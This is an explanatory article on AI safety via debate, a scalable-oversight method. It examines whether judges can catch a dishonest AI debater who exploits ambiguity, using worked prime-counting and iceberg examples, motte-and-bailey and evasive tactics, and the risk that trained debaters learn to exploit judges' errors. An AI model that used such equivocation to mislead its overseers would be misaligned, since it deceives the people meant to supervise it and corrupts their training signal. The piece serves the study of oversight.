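# Can judges detect ambiguity in AI debates on technical questions?

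## How a debate is meant to let a non-expert judge an expert

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a less capable AI model, decides which answer is better. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Other researchers have since tried it with human debaters and with language models, and studied it mathematically.

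A debater with the worse answer can equivocate, using a term in one sense to defend one step of an argument and in another sense to defend the next. A judge who misses the change may find each step sound and accept a false conclusion. The risk is greatest on technical questions, where the judge hardly knows the terms.

### Rewarding answers that nobody can check

Developers commonly fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or rank a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer that scored well. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Irving and colleagues distinguish three kinds of task. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. They cannot perform others, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done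 well. In the third kind, people cannot even recognise success, because the explanation is too hard to follow or the flaw too subtle to see. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if raters cannot separate true from false outputs, RLHF trains models to sound truthful without necessarily making them truthful.

Researchers call the search for a solution to this problem "scalable oversight". The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of an AI system writing a long report on public policy or scientific experimentation for someone who does not understand the science. Hiring an expert may not be enough, because even an expert would find it very difficult to judge the full output of an autonomous AI agent directly, according to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026).

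A second AI system can help the supervisor by pointing out flaws in the first one's answer. But an alleged flaw may also be too hard for the supervisor to assess, or may not be a flaw at all, in which case somebody has to point out the error in the criticism. That reply can have the same problems, and so can the next. Irving and colleagues therefore proposed debate, in which the two systems keep criticising each other until they reach something the supervisor can decide.

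### The game

The simplest version has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive the question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. The reward is zero-sum: whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the process with a choice of holiday. Asked where to go, Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali". Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, which the judge had not considered, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion may change with each statement. The debate ends when one debater concedes because it has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge does not have to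 know about every destination or hear every argument for and against these two.

Debaters are trained by playing this game many times through self-play, the method AlphaZero used to learn Go and chess. One model can play both sides, so the two are equally capable. To save human time, a second model can learn to predict the human verdicts and judge most of the games. After training, the user can take the answer from step 2 and skip the debate, so debate in this form is mainly a way to produce a training signal.

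The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater who lies will tend to lose to an equally able opponent who exposes the lie, and training should favour telling the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues present this as something to test, and they expect the answer to vary between settings. They did not want to force either debater to lie, so their version lets both pick the same answer. Most later experiments instead assign one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one, so that researchers can count how often the dishonest debater wins.

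### Recursion

The complete case for an answer to a hard question branches into reasons, objections to those reasons, and replies to the objections, and is too large for any judge to read in full. A debate follows a single path through it, which both debaters choose. At each turn, the dispute narrows to one claim inside the previous argument, a step called recursion.

Counting primes shows how much work a debate can save the judge. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500. Bob asks her how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. Her two numbers have to add up to 78,500, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a half with an error, Alice splits that half in turn, and after about twenty rounds they are arguing over whether one particular number is prime. The judge only has to check the addition in each round and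 whether that last number is prime. Irving and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for an idealised judge and debaters who play perfectly, though they call it only an analogy for debates between real systems.

A false conclusion needs at least one bad step, either a false premise or a failed inference, but a dishonest debater can surround that step with any amount of true and persuasive material. A judge who weighs the two cases as wholes will weigh that material too, so the verdict rests only on the last small claim in dispute. In competitive debating, speakers lose credit for any point they leave unanswered, but Irving and colleagues let a debater win by refuting just one of the opponent's arguments. They admit that judges may find this rule unnatural and may still believe one moving argument from a debater after seeing another of that debater's arguments exposed as misleading.

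Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that in unstructured debates between people, the dishonest debater could avoid precise answers and steer the discussion away from the weak parts of the argument. To narrow the dispute, they introduced fixed rounds. In each round, each debater states a set of claims and may object to the other's. One claim and its objection become the whole subject of the next round, and whoever wins the final round wins the debate. They also had the judge decide which of two answers is better, rather than whether a claim is true, because "true" is an unclear standard for many ordinary sentences.

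Recursive debate has two requirements. First, the honest debater must be able to find the bad step in an argument. Barnes and Christiano describe long arguments, which they call obfuscated, where neither debater can. Second, a claim must keep the same meaning from one round to the next. When a round ends, one claim goes forward without most of its context. If the dishonest debater then gives the claim a different reading from the one that supported the conclusion, the judge may rule correctly on the claim and still reward the wrong answer. Bob did not have this problem with the primes, because "prime" has one definition and the ranges have exact endpoints.

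### Consultancy and other points of comparison

To find out whether the opponent contributes anything, experimenters need a condition without one. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, correct half the time, while the judge asks questions and then chooses. They designed it as a worst-case version of RLHF, with a supervisor who depends on one adviser and cannot tell whether the adviser is honest. The consultant could write twice as much per turn as a single debater, so that judges in both conditions saw the same amount of argument each round. People filled every role, and many of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, and the debates were about two-thirds as long as the consultancies.

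Beating consultancy is a fairly weak test of debate, because a consultant who must argue for the wrong answer in half of all cases is a worse adviser than most AI systems would be if left alone. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) note this caveat to their own results in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, consider this the cleaner comparison, since it removes the critic without forcing the consultant to defend falsehoods. But judges in the 2024 experiments believed the open consultant equally often whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one, so training on their verdicts could reinforce its mistakes.

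A harder test compares the judge's answers after a debate with those the judge gives alone. If the judge does just as well alone, the debate has not improved the judge's answers.

### Two ways of making the judge weaker

Debate is meant for supervising systems more capable than people, but an experiment needs questions whose answers somebody already knows. Researchers therefore use a non-expert as the judge and test whether debate brings that person's accuracy closer to an expert's. The judge has to be at a disadvantage, and there are two main ways to arrange it.

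One way to test whether a non-expert can judge an expert is to hide information from the judge, so that the debaters know more rather than think better. Irving and colleagues did this in their first experiment, which used images of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the digit, but the judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels, which the debaters took turns revealing. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when the six pixels were random. When the debaters chose the pixels, and each had to declare in advance which digit it was arguing for, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. Michael and colleagues hid a text instead. Their debaters had read a science fiction story of about 28,000 characters that the judge had not read. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be verbatim quotation that the software marked as genuine. General knowledge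 was of almost no use to the judge because the stories were invented.

The other way is to show the judge everything and rely on a real difference in ability. Kenton and colleagues tested both ways in one study, with weaker language models judging stronger ones. When the judge could not see the source article, debate led to more accurate answers than the judge gave unaided. On questions in mathematics, science and logic, where nothing was hidden, the advantage was small or absent. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also hid nothing from their human judges. They asked non-experts about little-known scientific and technological developments before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy brought no improvement. The judges were choosing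 between two statements, so their final accuracy was still not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Good results from debates about a hidden story are weak evidence that judges can detect equivocation on technical questions. The judge of a hidden-story debate lacks access to the text but can understand its ordinary English, so many disputes can end in a quotation. In a dispute about physics or algebra, the judge may have every relevant sentence in view and not know what it means, and there is no equivalent of a verified quotation to settle which sense of a word the argument requires. The study by Carro and colleagues is closer in subject matter, but its rules required each debater to keep a consistent general stance on the topic, partly to stop debaters from exploiting linguistic ambiguity. It therefore leaves open how judges would have fared without that rule.

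### What has to go right when a word has two meanings

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe. One of its key assumptions is that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough. Several conditions must be met for this to hold against a debater who exploits double meanings, and each can fail while the others hold.

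Either the judge or the honest debater has to notice the change of meaning. The judge might catch it while reading, but the honest debater seems more likely to, since that debater understands the subject as well as the opponent does.

The honest debater must then get the point across within the judge's attention budget, which is how much text the judge can read and how much time the judge can spend on one debate. Budgets in experiments are small. Carro and colleagues allowed each debater three turns of about 100 words. Budgets in practice would probably be small too, because human time is typically among the most expensive resources in oversight, as *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) stresses. Establishing what one technical term means can take a whole turn, and an argument may contain several such terms.

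A judge who notices that a term has two readings still has to decide whether the argument depends on the ambiguity. Honest debaters write under the same limits and also leave terms loose, so penalizing every loose phrase would punish them along with dishonest debaters, while excusing every loose phrase would let equivocation through.

Debate has to work even for concepts the judge has never met. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, which the debaters narrow to a short inference: the "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, forgetful functors are unique, left adjoints are unique, so the free functor is unique. They suggest that a judge who knows no category theory can still check the form of this inference. They may be right, but when category theorists call left adjoints unique, they mean unique up to isomorphism, so there can be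 many distinct but equivalent ones. A judge who checks only the form can't know whether a later step needs the stricter everyday sense of "unique". Irving and colleagues themselves ask whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but hides a flaw.

Finally, the debaters will have trained against the judge. A trained debater may find an equivocation that a human volunteer would stumble on only once, and repeat it whenever it wins the debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge's errors by default unless the rules restrain them. They restrained theirs by capping critiques at 150 words or fewer, but acknowledge that a critic under that cap cannot always give enough detail or nuance to make its point clear.

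## What ambiguity is and how a debater can exploit it

In everyday English, people call almost anything unclear "ambiguous", including a film that ends without showing whether a character survives an operation. Philosophers and linguists use the word more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) defines an ambiguous expression as one with more than one legitimate interpretation in a language. This excludes expressions whose single meaning is blurred and those whose single meaning leaves out a detail. A dishonest debater can exploit all three, but the honest debater has to ask a different question to expose each one.

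### Kinds of unclear language

Some words have two senses. Linguists call this lexical ambiguity. For example, a medical paper may report that a drug caused a "significant" fall in blood pressure. A statistician means that a fall that large would be unlikely if the drug did nothing, but a patient may think it means a fall large enough to matter. In a big enough trial, even a tiny fall can be statistically significant. Readers can easily tell whether "bat" means the animal or a baseball bat, but closely related senses are harder to separate. Technical subjects are full of closely related senses because scientists have given stricter meanings to everyday words such as "force", "work" and "weight".

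In other sentences, every word has a clear meaning, but one of them could refer to more than one thing. In "The pump feeds the boiler, and it is overheating," "it" could be the pump or the boiler.

Ambiguity of scope comes from the way the parts of a sentence combine. Take "An input crashes every version of the program", and write C(i, v) for "input i crashes version v". The sentence has two readings:

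- ∃i ∀v C(i, v): there is one input that crashes all the versions.
- ∀v ∃i C(i, v): each version has some input that crashes it, perhaps a different one each time.

If a single input crashes every version, each version has an input that crashes it. The reverse doesn't follow, so a debater who has evidence only for the second, weaker reading can't conclude that blocking one input would fix the program.

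A vague word has borderline cases. For example, there is no exact density at which a gas starts to count as "dense", so the useful question is what cutoff the debater is using.

An underspecified statement has a clear meaning but omits a detail. "The sample contains carbon" is true whether the carbon is stable carbon-12 or radioactive carbon-14. The omission matters if somebody then argues that the sample is radioactive.

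It is often hard to tell which kind of unclear language a claim contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of ordering filet mignon. A customer who gets it raw will complain in a restaurant but not at a butcher's shop, yet it isn't obvious that "filet mignon" has a cooked sense and a raw sense. The classification matters less in a debate, because if one way of filling in a detail makes a claim true and another makes it support the conclusion, a debater can exploit the claim just as if it contained a word with two dictionary entries. "Ambiguity" here therefore covers any expression with two or more reasonable readings that differ in truth or in what follows from them.

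Most ambiguous sentences cause no trouble, because readers use context and common sense to pick the intended meaning. For example, "someone is in a car accident every ten seconds" could mean that the same person keeps crashing, but readers understand that it refers to different people. A judge in a recursive debate has less context and, if the subject is unfamiliar, may also lack the background knowledge to rule out an absurd reading.

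### Equivocation and the motte-and-bailey move

Philosophers have a standard example of equivocation:

1. All bachelors are necessarily unmarried.
2. John is a bachelor.
3. Therefore, John is necessarily unmarried.

The scope of "necessarily" is ambiguous. It may apply to the whole first sentence, □∀x(Bx → Ux), where □ means "necessarily", B "is a bachelor" and U "is unmarried". On this reading the sentence is true, since nobody can be both married and a bachelor, but it doesn't rule out that John could have married. Or "necessarily" may apply only to "unmarried", ∀x(Bx → □Ux). On this reading the conclusion follows, but the first sentence is false, because it implies that no bachelor could ever have married. The argument looks good only to a reader who uses the first reading when checking the first sentence and the second when checking the inference.

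A judge can't catch equivocation by checking the form of the argument as written. The argument appears to follow a valid pattern because the same words are in the right places and only their meaning has changed. With a formal fallacy, readers can readily see that the pattern is invalid, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fallacies.

Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, named a related move the "Motte and Bailey Doctrine", one of five rhetorical manoeuvres he accuses postmodernist writers of using. The name comes from a medieval castle. The bailey was a courtyard that people wanted to live in but could not easily defend, and the motte was a fortified mound they could retreat to. In an argument, the bailey is a bold claim and the motte is a modest one that resembles it. Someone might say that a drug "works", letting listeners think that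 it cures the disease. When a critic asks for evidence, the speaker claims to have meant only that the drug changes a marker in the blood. After the critic has gone, the speaker again talks as if the drug were a cure.

An argument can be equivocal before anyone challenges it, whereas the motte-and-bailey move is a response to a challenge. A dishonest debater can combine them by writing an equivocal argument and deciding what the ambiguous words meant only after seeing which step the opponent attacks.

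### How the defence changes with the attack

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe this problem in *Writeup* (2020), based on debates they ran at OpenAI in late 2019. People played the debaters, and most questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but a careful grasp of physical concepts. The team found that seemingly simple phrases often had several reasonable interpretations, and that the outcome of a debate could depend on which one the judge adopted.

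They reduce the dishonest argument to a simple form:

1. X is true.
2. X implies Y.
3. Therefore, Y.

Here Y is the false conclusion, and X is an ambiguous claim with two readings: X1, which is true but does not imply Y, and X2, which implies Y but is false.

If the honest debater attacks step 1 by saying that X is false, the dishonest debater replies that X meant X1, which is true. If the honest debater instead accepts X and attacks step 2, the dishonest debater replies that X meant X2, which does imply Y. Only one of the two disputes goes forward to the next round, so the dishonest debater has to give only one of these replies.

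A sound argument needs at least one reading of X on which both steps hold. In the dishonest argument, each step holds on some reading of X, but no single reading makes both hold. A judge who examines the steps one at a time, and interprets each as generously as possible, checks only whether each step holds on some reading, so the dishonest argument passes.

In the castle analogy, X2 is the bailey and X1 is the motte. Barnes and colleagues don't consider the two-reading case very serious in itself, since the honest debater can ask which meaning the opponent intended before choosing a step to attack. They worry more about claims that the debaters can't make precise in the amount of text the judge can read, because at least two readings will always remain.

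### Counting the number five twice

Barnes and colleagues illustrate their rules with a debate about prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The honest debater narrows the dispute to the numbers up to 10, where the opponent claims five primes. There are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7).

To defend the count of five, the dishonest debater splits the range again and claims that there are two primes "between 5 and 10". That leaves three primes up to 5, which is correct (2, 3 and 5), so the total seems to add up. But "between 5 and 10" may or may not include 5.

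| Reading of "between 5 and 10" | Primes in the interval | Are there two? | Can the judge add the two counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 is included | 5 and 7 | Yes | No, because both intervals contain 5 |
| 5 is excluded | 7 | No | Yes, because the intervals do not overlap |

This example fits the schema, with X as "there are two primes between 5 and 10" and Y as "there are five primes up to 10". X is true if the range includes 5, but Y follows from X only if the range excludes 5, which makes X false.

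If the honest debater says there is only one prime between 5 and 10, the dishonest debater can list 5 and 7. If the honest debater says instead that the two counts don't add up to a count of the whole range, the dishonest debater can say that the second interval obviously starts after 5, so no number appears twice. Each reply uses the word "between" in a natural way.

Anyone who suspects a trick in this example can find it easily, because only the interval's endpoints are unclear, and the upper one doesn't matter since 10 is not prime. Asking whether the interval includes 5 resolves the ambiguity, and in the illustration the honest debater asks this of an earlier copy of the opponent. Writing the interval with "<" and "≤" would have prevented the problem, but few arguments in ordinary language have such precise notation available.

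### The iceberg in the tub

In a harder case from the physics debates, an iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over.

The conclusion is wrong even if the tub is full to the brim. A floating object displaces its own weight of water. The air in the bubble weighs almost nothing, so losing it barely changes the iceberg's weight or the amount of water it displaces. The iceberg does sink lower, though, because water replaces the air and more of the ice has to go under to keep it afloat.

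Suppose the ice weighs 920 grams and has a volume of 1,000 cubic centimetres. The bubble adds another 200 cubic centimetres and lies entirely below the waterline. When the air escapes, water fills the hole.

| Volume below the waterline, in cubic centimetres | Before the air escapes | After the air escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Ice | 720 | 920 |
| Air | 200 | 0 |
| Ice and air together | 920 | 920 |

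In the schema, X is "the displacement of the iceberg increases" and Y is "the water spills over". If "the iceberg" means only the ice, X is true, since the volume of ice under water rises from 720 to 920. But this doesn't make the tub overflow, because the extra ice replaces air that was already displacing water. If "the iceberg" means the whole object, including any air inside it, an increase in its displacement would make a full tub overflow, but X is false because the total displacement is 920 both before and after.

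If the honest debater denies that the displacement increases, the dishonest debater will therefore reply that more ice is under water than before, which the judge can easily verify by imagining the iceberg sinking. If the honest debater denies that the water spills over, the dishonest debater will reply that an object taking up more room in a full tub must push some water out, which is also true. The dishonest debater never has to defend a false statement about physics and only has to avoid saying which iceberg the first half of the argument was about.

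"The iceberg" is not the only loose expression here. Barnes and colleagues go through the phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg" and find several more readings:

- The displacement may be the volume of ice below the waterline, or the displacement that the weight of the ice causes. Before the air escapes, these are 720 and 920 cubic centimetres in the example above. The figure based on weight is larger because the ice also has to hold the submerged air under water.
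- "Weight" may mean mass multiplied by gravity, or the force with which the iceberg presses down. The force is slightly smaller, because the surrounding air buoys the iceberg up a little.
- An iceberg displaces air as well as water, so a debater could be talking about either or both.

Any of these choices can decide whether a sentence about displacement is correct. "Iceberg", "displacement" and "weight" have two readings each, which gives up to eight combinations, and whether to count air is a further choice. Not all eight will make sense in every sentence, but the honest debater has to think of the ones that do and work out which the opponent could use.

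The iceberg example is closer than the primes example to the questions people would want debate for. A judge can see that an interval has endpoints and that somebody ought to specify them, but the word "iceberg" gives no sign that the air inside might or might not be part of it. Volume and displacement are fairly familiar, and Barnes and colleagues expect much worse trouble with concepts that are more complex and less familiar to the judge.

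### Why the judge cannot simply penalise ambiguous statements

A rule against ambiguous statements would block the iceberg argument, but it would also block the correct reply. An honest debater would naturally reply that the iceberg's displacement stays the same. That reply is true of the whole object and false of the ice alone, so it is ambiguous in the same way as the statement it contradicts.

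Even careful, honest debaters can't avoid such statements, because they have too little room. Barnes and colleagues allowed 250 characters for a whole argument, including the claim under dispute and two to four supporting claims. A debater who has to introduce an unfamiliar concept in that space can only describe it roughly, and a rough description may fit many concepts. More room would help only up to a point, because each definition adds words that an opponent can question.

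A softer rule that penalised whichever debater was less precise might still favour the wrong side. A dishonest debater defending a common misconception can use everyday words in their everyday sense, while the honest debater may have to explain a distinction that is new to the judge. The rule would also reward debaters for finding fault with wording that is clear enough, which a dishonest debater can do as well as an honest one.

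The judge therefore has to assess how the argument uses the ambiguity. On the whole-object reading of "The iceberg's displacement stays the same, so the water does not spill over", the premise is true and the conclusion follows. The dishonest argument has no reading that meets both conditions. To see the difference, the judge has to keep two steps of the argument in mind and compare them under the same interpretation, which is harder than spotting a loose phrase.

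### Similar problems that need other remedies

Barnes and colleagues, and later Barnes and Christiano, found several other tactics and accidents that a judge might easily mistake for exploited ambiguity, and they tried a different remedy for each. Obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can locate the flaw, are also a separate problem, because every term in them may be clear.

**Evasiveness.** An evasive debater avoids committing to anything, even to a sentence with an unclear meaning, as an equivocating debater would. In one debate about the iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice froze unevenly, so that its density varied from place to place. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand the question. They asked what "the density varying" meant and whether the overall density stayed constant, then added a question of their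 own to take control of the discussion. In free-text debates, judges found it hard to keep track of which questions each side had answered.

The team addressed this with the fixed rounds, in which each debater had to concede or challenge every objection the opponent raised. This made points harder to ignore, but it exposed the problem of ambiguity. A debater who could no longer avoid making a specific claim could still interpret that claim in whatever way was convenient.

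A debater can mislead the judge with true claims that have a misleading implication, even without using any word in two senses. For example, they might say that the tub was full, that the ice sinks when the air escapes, and that more ice is now under water. All three statements are true and reasonably clear, but together they suggest that water must spill over. Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters often argued this way, breaking the problem down incorrectly and then making individually true claims within that framework.

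Structured rounds don't solve this, and can make it worse. If the honest debater has to pick one claim to dispute and every claim is true, they have nothing to pick. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to each round, asking which answer is better given everything the debaters have said in that round. The honest debater could choose this question as the subject of the next round and explain why the true claims don't support the conclusion. In the tub example, the debater would explain that the extra ice under water only replaces the submerged air.

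**Claims with no clear truth value.** Some sentences are hard to call true or false. Barnes and Christiano mention the philosophers' example "The King of France is bald". France has no king, so the sentence isn't true, but calling it false might suggest that France has a king with hair. Bertrand Russell argued that its negation, "The present king of France is not bald", is ambiguous in scope. It can mean that there is no bald king of France, which is true, or that France has a king who is not bald, which is false.

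In a less exotic case from physics, "the water level stays the same" is a good answer to the iceberg problem, although it isn't strictly true because some water evaporates. The team avoided such disputes by having the judge compare answers. A judge can prefer "the level stays the same" to "the water spills over" without deciding whether an approximation counts as true. Comparing answers doesn't prevent equivocation, because which answer is better may still depend on what a word in them means.

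Sometimes the question itself is ambiguous, even though the debaters' language is clear. While preparing dishonest arguments, Barnes and colleagues found that several promising physics questions left out details, and that one could reasonably argue for an answer other than the official one. In such a debate, the supposedly dishonest debater may be correctly answering a different reading of the question.

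Kenton and colleagues found the same problem in debates between language models. They examined 12 debates in which their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had chosen the wrong answer to a question from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to tempt language models into repeating common falsehoods. In six of the 12, the question was naturally ambiguous and the dishonest debater successfully interpreted it in a way that supported its own answer. Of 12 wrong verdicts on artificial logic puzzles, they attributed 11 to the judge's own logical errors and none to ambiguity. These samples are small and contain only debates that the judge got wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often an ambiguous question misleads a judge. Some of the six errors may also be due more to the questions than to the judge, who had to guess which reading the answer key's writers had in mind.

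Barnes and Christiano saw ambiguous questions as mostly a by-product of their experiments, and didn't want debates to turn into arguments about the wording of a physics book. Longer explanations of each question would still have left some ambiguity, so they introduced a "question-definer", who told the debaters what the question meant when they asked and whose answers were final. The question-definer knew about as much physics as the judge and could read other problems from the same book to learn which simplifications its author usually made. The question-definer saw neither the debate nor the answer to the problem, and so could not adjust a definition to suit one side. This works for the wording of the question, which is the same for both debaters from the start, but it can't settle what a debater meant by "the displacement due to the iceberg". The debater introduced that phrase, so nobody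 else can know what it was supposed to mean, and even the debater may not have had a clear meaning in mind.

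## Whether judges notice a change of meaning on their own

A judge reading the iceberg argument without help must notice that "the iceberg" means the ice alone in one step and the ice with its air in the next. To reach the right verdict, the judge must also work out which debater is exploiting the change, since both use the phrase, and whether the conclusion depends on it. Psychologists have spent decades studying whether people notice such changes, mainly by asking them trick questions.

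### Errors that readers overlook

"How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Most people answer "two", even if they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this a semantic illusion, and Erickson and Mattson documented it in 1981. *Moses and the Ark*, a doctoral thesis by Büttner (2002), lists their results alongside those of later experiments. In their first experiment, participants saw each question on a screen for five seconds and overlooked the wrong word 52.3% of the time, but this figure is based on only four trick questions. In later experiments, participants read from a booklet at their own pace and missed 26.5% of errors when marking statements true or false and 35.8% when answering questions. Erickson and Mattson also checked that participants knew the correct facts, so ignorance doesn't explain the misses.

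Barton and Sanford (1993) asked people where the survivors of an air crash should be buried. According to Büttner, 60% noticed that survivors are alive and don't need burying. When the question called these people injured, wounded or maimed instead, only 17.5% noticed. Calling someone a survivor states that they are alive, while calling them injured only assumes it. In another experiment, 26% to 46% of participants noticed the problem when the question was about a plane crash, compared with 73% to 93% when it was about a bicycle crash. A plane crash brings deaths and burials to mind, so a question about burial seems to fit. But when Barton and Sanford directed readers' attention to the problem, every reader found it.

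These results fit a general account in *Good Enough Representations in Language Comprehension* by Ferreira, Bailey and Ferraro (2002), who argue that people often process language only in part and settle for a good enough interpretation. Some of their evidence comes from "garden-path" sentences, whose openings are easy to misread. In "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib", most readers at first think that Anna dressed the baby, and they may still believe it after working out the grammar. Frances (2024), in *Good enough processing*, reviews two decades of research on this proposal. Under the proposal, people also leave ambiguities unresolved unless the task forces them to think harder. If so, a judge may never decide what "the iceberg" covers, and would then have no first reading that a second could contradict.

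Emphasis has a large effect on whether people notice a wrong word. Brédart and Modolo (1988, also reported by Büttner) tested French sentences of the form "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the ark". Participants missed the error 9.2% of the time when this construction highlighted the wrong word and 34.1% when it highlighted a different one. A debater can also choose what to emphasise. "The iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases" draws attention to the sinking and the increase, and presents "the iceberg" as already identified.

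Reminding people of the facts helps them notice errors only slightly more often. Reder and Kusbit (1991) had some participants study the relevant facts just before the test. These participants answered faster and got more ordinary questions right, but they still missed 31% of the errors, compared with 35% for those who hadn't studied. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) instead asked participants a preliminary question. Participants missed 30% of the errors when this question drew attention to how the right and wrong names differed, 41% when it stressed what the names had in common, and 42% when it was irrelevant. This suggests that defining a technical term in a debate might help the judge less than asking a question that contrasts its two senses, though nobody in these experiments was judging an argument.

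### How a debate differs from a trick question

In a semantic illusion, the experimenter replaces the right word with a wrong one, and readers can find the error if they stop to compare the sentence with what they know. An equivocating debater keeps the same word but changes what it refers to, so each sentence may be true on some reasonable reading. To notice the change, the judge has to compare two sentences with each other.

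*Linguistic focus and good-enough representations* (2004) reports experiments that required this kind of comparison. Readers saw a short text twice and tried to detect any word that had changed. The results suggest that people don't always take in the full meaning of a word, and that they take in more when the sentence puts the word in focus. This task is closer to judging a debate than the Moses question is, but it is easier than judging in one respect, because the change was visible in the text. A judge who compares two rounds of the iceberg debate word by word will find the same noun in both.

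The judge also knows less. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, give the example of readers who accept a statement that the Atlantic is the largest ocean, yet later show that they know it is the Pacific. A non-expert judging a dispute about buoyancy may lack the relevant knowledge, however carefully they read.

Debate judges are better placed in other ways, because they have more than five seconds, a debater who wants to expose the error, and good reason to suspect that somebody is misleading them. Warnings help, but only partly. Van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans (1997) asked participants to decide whether questions were accurately phrased. According to Büttner's summary, participants missed 32.9% of the errors when told to give speed and accuracy equal weight, and 18.3% when told to put accuracy first. *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies*, a thesis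 from the University of Glasgow, also found that detection varied with the instructions and with how much else the reader had to process, and a judge has a lot else to process in a debate full of unfamiliar terms.

More suspicion can also reduce accuracy. In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, people who read questions in a hard-to-read font were better at spotting the distorted ones but answered fewer of the undistorted ones correctly. A judge who distrusts every phrase might catch more equivocations but also reject more sound arguments.

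Given these differences, the percentages from semantic illusion studies are poor estimates of how often a judge would miss an equivocation. The studies do show that competent readers can overlook an error in a single short sentence about something they know.

### Human judges in OpenAI's debates

OpenAI's 2019 debates are a closer match, because the judges had to choose between two sustained arguments on physics. Barnes and colleagues began with largely free-form debates, in which the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters. The researchers planned to show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They would compare the workers' accuracy after reading a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer.

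They gave up this plan partly because workers on the platform tried to finish each task as fast as possible, and screening for able workers didn't solve the problem. The team then turned to better judges, who could also interact with the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even with very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

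So haste was not the only problem, but it is hard to say how much double meanings contributed. The judges also faced evasive answers, and the debaters tended to repeat the most compelling part of their case in slightly different words. Barnes and colleagues call the debates unreliable but do not count how many wrong verdicts came from a shift of meaning that the judge missed.

Barnes and Christiano next recruited judges through Positly, a service that finds participants for online studies. The verdicts were poor again, at least partly because some judges were inattentive or weak at critical reasoning. Such judges make an experiment hard to interpret, since a dishonest debater may win because the rules of the debate are flawed or because the judge wasn't reading. The team therefore screened applicants with a short two-part test. Applicants had to answer all five questions on attentiveness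 and critical reasoning correctly, and had to get at least one question wrong on a quiz of physics problems much easier than the ones in the debates.

The second requirement excluded people who knew too much physics, because a judge who could solve the problem unaided might choose the right answer whatever the debaters wrote. Together, the two requirements selected careful reasoners who lacked the relevant knowledge, as people would when judging AI systems more expert than themselves.

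Passing the test doesn't show that someone will notice a change of meaning. A person can follow an argument well and still not know that "displacement due to the iceberg" has several readings, because thinking of them requires some knowledge of physics. The screening may have made double meanings harder to catch by removing the applicants most likely to know about them, though this also makes the test realistic.

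### Language models

A language model can judge far more debates than people can, so its ability to notice ambiguity may matter more for training. Models do well when someone tells them what to look for. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compares Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek 3.2 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro on business tasks with three planted ambiguities. The researchers gave the models a list of ambiguity types with examples and required them to name exactly three.

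All four models were nearly perfect at identifying imprecise definitions and inconsistent facts, with F1 scores above 0.93. (F1 combines the share of a model's reports that are correct with the share of planted problems it finds, and its maximum is 1.) They differed much more on ambiguity that came from the wording itself. DeepSeek had trouble finding it, while most of what GPT-5.1 reported was right but it missed a good deal. A shift like the one in the iceberg argument seems closer to this type than to a badly written definition. A judge in a debate also doesn't know how many ambiguities there are, if any.

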